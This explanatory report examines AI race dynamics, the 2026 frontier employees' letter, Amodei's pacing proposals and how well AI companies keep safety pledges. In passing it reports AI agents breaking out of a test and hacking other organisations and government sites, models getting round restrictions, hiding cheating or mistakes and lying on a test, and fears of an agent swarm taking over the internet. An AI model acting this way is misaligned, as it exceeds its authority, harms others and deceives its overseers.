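### How rivals push a careful builder

Real builders, unlike those in the model, gain something by being first. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, raised this problem in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future.

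Yudkowsky replied that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked fatal, and that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those, because someone else might build AGI first. In the essay he had suggested that they vividly feared being overtaken, while killing billions of people by mistake didn't seem quite real to them. Another reader pointed out that building AGI faster is only useful if the plan leads to a good outcome.

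Carl Shulman, another commenter, agreed that taking fewer precautions to beat a more reckless rival can sometimes be right, but warned that people apply the argument in a biased way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it takes full care and 10% if it cuts corners, and it believes its only rival has a 50% chance. The builder will finish first one time in four if it takes full care, and one time in two if it cuts corners. Whoever finishes first determines the outcome.

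- With full care, the total risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 50%, or about 39%.
- With corners cut, it is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 30%.

If a builder is right that its rival is less careful, it does better for the world by cutting corners. But if the rival is just as careful and believes the same about the builder, both cut corners, and the risk is 10% when it could have been 5%. Builders see one another only from the outside, and each has a motive to think the worst of its rivals.

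### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter describing this trap. The signatories say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately.

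The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind also signed. Their views differed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

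The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

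That meant people risked little by signing the letter, particularly at companies that endorsed it, so a signature is weak evidence that any one signatory is careful. The letter is better evidence about competition, because senior people were admitting that their companies would find it hard to slow down alone. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that the default interest of each company and country is to accelerate as hard as possible, even if this is bad for humanity.

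Amodei signed the letter's statement about competitive pressure four months before he promised that Anthropic would not give in to business pressure. The statement and the promise can both be true if Anthropic is an exception or if governments remove the pressure in time, but an outsider shouldn't assume either condition holds.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the hack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group might be able to take over the whole internet.

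He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic would commit alone only to the evaluators, and the other two steps depended on other companies and governments.

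Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, mentions a Bloomberg report that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold what they developed.

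Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times said the proposal was meant to preserve an American monopoly. Some commentators dismissed it as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, and others thought that only stopping AI entirely would be enough.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei didn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Under that limit, if China were nine months behind, American companies could delay by at most nine months, even if the safety work needed longer.

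A version of the unilateralist's curse also applies to an agreement that everyone must join, since one refusal can spoil it. Suppose a slowdown would be worth +1, ten parties must all agree, and their estimates have the same errors as before. There is an 82% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse, even if all ten want only what is best for the world.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. They would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and pace the frontier as a whole. A law can cover a company that would never have volunteered, so rivals have less reason to cut corners. But an American law can't bind a Chinese builder, and Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

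### Whether it matters who leads

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, an action has the same value whoever takes it. Amodei rejects this for AI. He objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can look inside them, and whether it will hold one back when something looks wrong.

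He also claims that a careful company can improve the others, in what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

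Suppose that somebody will certainly build a powerful system, that a careful company has a 40% chance of being first, and that it would then have a 5% chance of doing harm. If the company didn't exist, its rivals would take its place.

| Situation | Chance of harm if a rival is first | Total chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The careful company doesn't exist | 25% | 25% |
| It exists and doesn't affect its rivals | 25% | 17% |
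| Its example makes them more careful | 15% | 11% |
| Its competition makes them hurry | 40% | 26% |

The company is equally careful in the last three rows, so whether the world is better off with it depends on how it affects its rivals. It does more harm than good if it pushes their figure above about 38%. An outsider could know everything about the company's sincerity, structure and designs and still not know which row applies. The table leaves out timing. If the company brings powerful AI forward by two years, everyone has two years less to prepare.

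One outside laboratory could test models from several companies under the same conditions to see whether one company's models consistently behaved better than others of similar ability. Large, lasting differences between companies would support judging builders individually. If behaviour varied more between one company's successive models than between companies, the builder's identity would matter less.

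Amodei's story about recruits is testable too. Researchers could check whether rivals copied practices that attracted staff faster than they copied practices candidates had never heard of. They would have to allow for other causes. For example, other companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did so in 2023, but governments were also asking for such policies. To detect the opposite effect, researchers could check whether companies shorten their safety tests after a competitor's release.

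The value of restraint depends on how soon someone else catches up. If a company withholds a model and a rival sells an equally capable one six weeks later, the restraint has delayed that capability's release by only six weeks, but the company's decision matters a great deal if nobody matches the model for two years.

The best-known incidents so far support both sides. Amodei writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's but less severe happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's had happened to it. The problem occurred at several companies, which supports judging the group, but the differences in severity suggest that individual builders may matter too. There have been too few incidents to tell how much of those differences came from care and how much from luck.

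## Whether AI companies have kept their safety promises

The leading AI companies have made public safety promises since at least 2023, and enough of the deadlines have passed for outsiders to check whether the companies kept them.

### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

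The commitments were too vague to check directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A company could earn a point each for storing the weights securely, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

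Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement on about half, so the criteria helped, but the scores still involve a lot of judgement.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarking | Help people tell when AI made a recording or image | 92% |
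| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Have people attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |
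| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased models from theft | 23% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four points, or 13%. One point that OpenAI missed, and that only Google and Inflection earned, was for empowering trust and safety teams.

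The average for watermarking is high partly because many companies got full marks for not making models that produce sound or images, although the eight that do make them still averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has 0% in their text and 100% in their grid of results. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0% on weight security.

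A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company. They did not use news reports or leaks, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme for catching spies and good reasons not to describe it. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published evidence, and the share they met could be higher.

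Actual compliance could also be lower than the scores suggest, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Companies and outsiders can also disagree in good faith about what a promise meant. Meta claimed it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication.

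All 16 companies signed essentially the same text, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%, so an outsider could infer very little from the fact that a company had signed. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and the date of signing were more useful. The forum's six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, those companies were partly promising to do what they would have done anyway. To find out whether signing changed companies' conduct, researchers would also have to score companies that never signed, or score the signatories' conduct before they signed.

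### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on more than a single set of promises. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety tests, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas.

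| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

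An A is worth 4.0 and a D 1.0. The weakest area across the industry was "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, ranks DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the Future of Life Institute's own table ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The story also contradicts itself by placing xAI, in seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek. One line of the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for that grade. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01, which is too little to show that one is safer.

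This was the fourth edition, and no fifth seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate project that looks at how models behave as autonomous agents. That project also found large differences between models, with open models doing worst.

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. Its reviewers noted that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust the requirements if competitors behave differently, and judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute also found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from their companies' commercial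 and political conduct. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### What the grades measure

The grades mostly reflect what outsiders can see a company doing. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

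Because all six areas count equally, a company could raise its overall score by 0.33, about one step in the overall grade, by moving from a D to a B in information sharing. It could do this without changing anything about its models. The institute says in a two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Such pressure is likely to improve companies' paperwork first, and may then improve their conduct.

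The institute also takes sides in the debate. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A careful company could disagree with that proposal. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

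Chinese companies may publish few voluntary commitments because they expect the state to set the rules. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but left them to decide how much a binding national rule should count compared with an American company's voluntary policy.

Mistral, which releases open models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators. One of them is whether a company stops users from training the safeguards out of its models, which is very hard to prevent once users have the weights. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to the survey. His reply explains some of the missing evidence but doesn't address the objection.

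Openness doesn't explain all of Mistral's poor result, though. In May 2024 Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Publishing a framework is no harder for a developer of open models, but by June 2026 Mistral still hadn't published one. Neither had Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu. These are unusually clear broken promises because the task was definite, the deadline has passed and anyone can check.

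### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic's pledge to pause AI development was more ambitious than anything in the White House commitments. It was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023, and the company has kept a public record of its changes to the policy. The framework grouped safeguards into levels, with a stricter level required for a model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

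Anthropic's promise was good by the usual standards, since it specified what would trigger a pause. But the company wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results. It also left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined, intending to work them out as its models approached those levels.

| Date | Version | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | 1.0 | First policy |
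| October 2024 | 2.0 | Allows six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and splits the one for automating AI research in two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that the third level of security must stop |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy and removes the old pause pledge |
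| April 2026 | 3.1 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors |

In its history of the policy, Anthropic admits to several small failures in the first year. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few outsiders would have learned of them if the company hadn't reported them.

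The policy faced a more important test in May 2025, when Anthropic's models had become so capable that the company could no longer rule out needing the third level of safeguards. Anthropic kept its promise and introduced them, including programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. But earlier that month it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which made the promise somewhat easier to keep.

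By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next level in its safety policy. On 10 February, the company decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to be sure. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models arrived before the results. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels by itself. The research organisation RAND had described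 security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also set public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and said it would grade its own progress. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security. It had done so by April, and then set more detailed goals for the projects.

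The announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers pausing in an appendix on competitors, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the same appendix. The statement in version 3.1 that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit adds little, because any company can do that.

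Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, defended the new version of the company's policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking only for himself. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was making it impossible for itself to back out later.

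That concession helps the critics. Anthropic benefited from that impression among recruits and legislators for more than two years. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The risk of leaving the lead to less careful rivals is a serious reason to drop the pledge, but Anthropic could have weighed that risk before making the pledge.

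One of the institute's reviewers went further, saying that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. OpenAI adopted its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The latest frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta date from April 2026, two months after the rewrite. Anthropic may have made it easier for those two companies to retreat, but both were under the same commercial pressure.

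### Revising a promise and breaking one

Anthropic didn't clearly break its pledge. By its own account, it had put in place the safeguards its models required, so the pledge had never obliged it to stop. It then changed the policy publicly and explained why. Employees could object or leave, and legislators could stop relying on the pledge, chances they don't get when a company quietly ignores a promise.

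The difference between dropping a promise and breaking it matters less to someone trying to predict a company's conduct. A promise that a company drops as soon as keeping it looks burdensome is no better a guide to its behavior under pressure than one it would have broken at the same point. Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards at what it calls reasonable cost, and rewrote the policy before reaching the levels it expected to be much harder. The theory of costly signals predicts this pattern for any promise that a company can abandon with little penalty.

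Outsiders should therefore find out who can change a promise and how much notice they must give. Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect the day the company announced it. According to the institute's reviewers, OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on the company's safety framework. The reviewers also found that xAI has no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions, so it could release a model that crossed a threshold without breaking any of its own rules.

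In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

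Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had not published a way to calculate the figure, so outsiders can't verify the shortfall. OpenAI had promised to devote to safety a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, though many people thought it had promised a fifth of all its computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and its total then tripled every year, the promised 20 units would be less than 1% of the total three years later. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI failed to deliver even the smaller amount, and it didn't publish a revised promise as Anthropic did.

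The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept two narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract.

Anthropic gave up a contract and angered a powerful customer to keep its stated limits, which is some of the best evidence that a company's stated limits can predict its conduct. But the limits may permit more than an outsider would expect from hearing only that Anthropic restricts military use. A journalist later asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the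 final decision.

### Lobbying on safety laws

A company that values its voluntary promises might be expected to welcome a law that makes its rivals keep them too. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy and found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety regulation. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 and backtracked on legislation in Illinois within a month. The reviewers also pointed to its connection with Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The connection is partly through OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who is one of the fund's main donors.

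The reviewers saw a gap between the public warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the political conduct of its parent company. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but his company xAI has said little about most legislation.

A company can oppose a law and still support its purpose. The bill may be badly drafted, and a company that operates across the United States has an ordinary reason to prefer one national law to fifty state ones. Lobbying is more revealing when a company fights a requirement that it already claims to meet. Such a company has little ground to object to the cost of complying, so it may want to remain free to stop. Positions can also change. In September 2026, after the institute had finished collecting evidence, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety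 rules.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having an option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. The institute pointed out that they would use it only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Each company could keep to that position indefinitely without pausing. Both stopped some of their work within three months, although those conditions had not been met.

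OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level of danger for cyberattacks in its safety framework, Reuters reported. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The company acted while it was still uncertain, which is roughly what a safety framework is for. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

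Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. OpenAI went further in late September, pausing other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models without setting a date to resume. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

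No law required these stops, but nearly all of them followed incidents in which the companies' own models had broken into other organisations' systems or got around restrictions. Even a careless company has reasons to stop after such an incident, because it may face lawsuits and investigations and can't easily sell an agent that might attack somebody. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose again that 30% of builders are careful.

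| Situation | Careful builders that pause | Careless builders that pause | Chance that a builder that pauses is careful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a serious public incident | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| With no incident | 20% | 2% | 81% |

On these figures, a pause after an incident raises the estimate only from 30% to 36%, whereas a pause that nobody was demanding would raise it to 81%. The August pauses were mostly of the first kind. They also required fairly little sacrifice. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, so the delay didn't keep its newest product off the market for long.

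Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, before any customer had used the model, and gave up a planned release. But it made the decision after two months of bad publicity, and it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its business customers might have held it back too. The open-ended pause in September could be the most expensive of these decisions, depending on how long it lasts and how far rivals get.

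Anthropic's pause is evidence against relying on the text of pledges. In February the company removed its promise to stop training when its safeguards were inadequate. In August, after its models had caused trouble, it stopped some of its training because it wanted better safeguards. An outsider who had read only the policy would have thought a pause more likely under the old version than under the new one.

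## What publication and secrecy reveal

Most of the evidence on AI companies' promises comes from documents the companies chose to publish. A company that publishes its methods lets outsiders check its claims, but it also helps others build the same thing. One that keeps quiet may be holding back a dangerous technique, protecting a trade secret or hiding how little safety work it has done, and outsiders can't tell which.

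### The argument over openness

Goertzel ran OpenCog as an open-source project. He and Pitt defended that choice in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), arguing that public code attracts more criticism than private code and that outside theorists can find specific flaws in a design only if they can see it. They distrusted elite groups that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They doubted that secrecy would keep a powerful system out of the wrong hands, since someone could seize the project by force, subvert its leaders or defect with what they knew.

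Goertzel and Pitt addressed the obvious worry that terrorists would copy published code. They argued that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, because their members rarely had the skill to turn research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could quantify this, and called their preference for openness an intuition.

Their reply was reasonable for source code in 2012 but is weaker for a finished model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working system, and a capable model can supply some of the skill that such groups lacked. The argument about criticism is also weaker, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code.

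The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness about science and code to speed up AI and spread its benefits, which he thought mostly good in the short and medium term. He thought openness could be dangerous near the end of a race. A builder with a year's lead can spend up to a year on precautions, but if it publishes everything, its lead shrinks to the time rivals need to copy its work. He favoured partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

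In Bostrom's view, a careful builder would publish its safety methods and keep its most powerful techniques secret. A careless company would do the same for commercial reasons, since safety papers improve its reputation and secrecy protects its product.

In 2019 OpenAI chose a course between openness and secrecy by releasing GPT-2 in stages, because it feared people would use the language model to write fake news or impersonate others. In February it released a version a twelfth the size of the full model. Bigger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 of computing, so OpenAI had kept such a model from the public for only about six months.

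A company's decision to withhold a model is easier to trust when independent experts have seen the model. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and critics had called OpenAI's delay in releasing it a publicity stunt. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thinks the caution was reasonable at the time because OpenAI didn't know what it had. Anthropic had a more specific reason to withhold Claude Mythos in 2026, which was the model's skill at cyberattacks. Mowshowitz admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for this, but argues that a bluff would quickly have backfired because the company had given the model to large security firms.

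Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. He also said that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, still argues for open release with fewer reservations, saying that people who can download a model own it and need nobody's permission to use it. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also finds that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can test such a model as much as they like without learning how its builder made it. They can do even less with a model offered only through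 an online interface. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), summarising a Stanford report, says that companies most often released their notable 2025 models this way and rarely shared the training code.

Safe Superintelligence published almost no technical work in its first year. Publishing little fits its plan to sell nothing until it has a safe superintelligence, and avoids helping rivals. But outsiders would see the same thing if the company's safety research were failing.

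### What each kind of document can show

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | How able the builder is | How careful it is |
| Safety research | Which dangers its staff understand | Whether its products use the findings |
| System card | Which tests it ran on a model, and the results | Which tests it left out |
| Safety framework | What it says it will do | Whether it does so |
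| Incident report | What went wrong, and how quickly it admitted this | What it missed or kept quiet |

Capability research is mostly evidence of how likely the builder is to produce a powerful system, so an impressive paper is a reason to take the project more seriously, whatever its authors think about risk. Safety research is evidence that people at the project understand the dangers. For example, OpenAI's report that one of its models had learned to hide its cheating showed that some staff knew about the problem, but not whether the company had stopped using the training method that caused it.

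Published safety frameworks "have weak teeth", according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), partly because some lack numerical thresholds. xAI's framework of August 2025 did have one, which barred the company from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, says that AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, discovered the breach and that xAI's own documents revealed it.

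The case counts against xAI, but outsiders caught it only because the company had published both a number and a result. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model without breaking any stated rule.

Incident reports raise a similar problem, because the company that reports the most incidents may be the most honest. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases from the previous six months in which its models had behaved worryingly, for example by getting round restrictions, making up data or hiding mistakes. The Insider's *OpenAI раскрыла шесть случаев «тревожного поведения» своих ИИ-моделей* reports that OpenAI admitted disclosing such cases unsystematically and not often enough. The company promised a new system that would favour disclosure even when a case's importance was unclear.

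The delay before a company discloses an incident is more useful for judging danger than the number of reports. OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites without permission. Later that September, the company apologised for its response, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies details, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A careful company might also wait until it was sure of the facts, but the agencies couldn't protect their systems from a problem they didn't know about.

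### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with each major model that advanced the state of the art. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It published a short report in mid-April. OpenAI had released its Deep Research agent weeks before publishing the agent's system card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

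xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025 and didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed, according to Today Headline's *Elon Musk's xAI’s newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. A researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called the omission "reckless". xAI published a card in August. Musk has warned since 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so anyone judging xAI by its founder's stated concern would have expected it to be among the first to publish.

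A late model card suggests that the company cared more about the launch date than about letting outsiders check its work before millions of people used the model, though it doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

Companies also disagree with their critics about when a new version needs a new card. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on this new model, but Google hasn't confirmed that.

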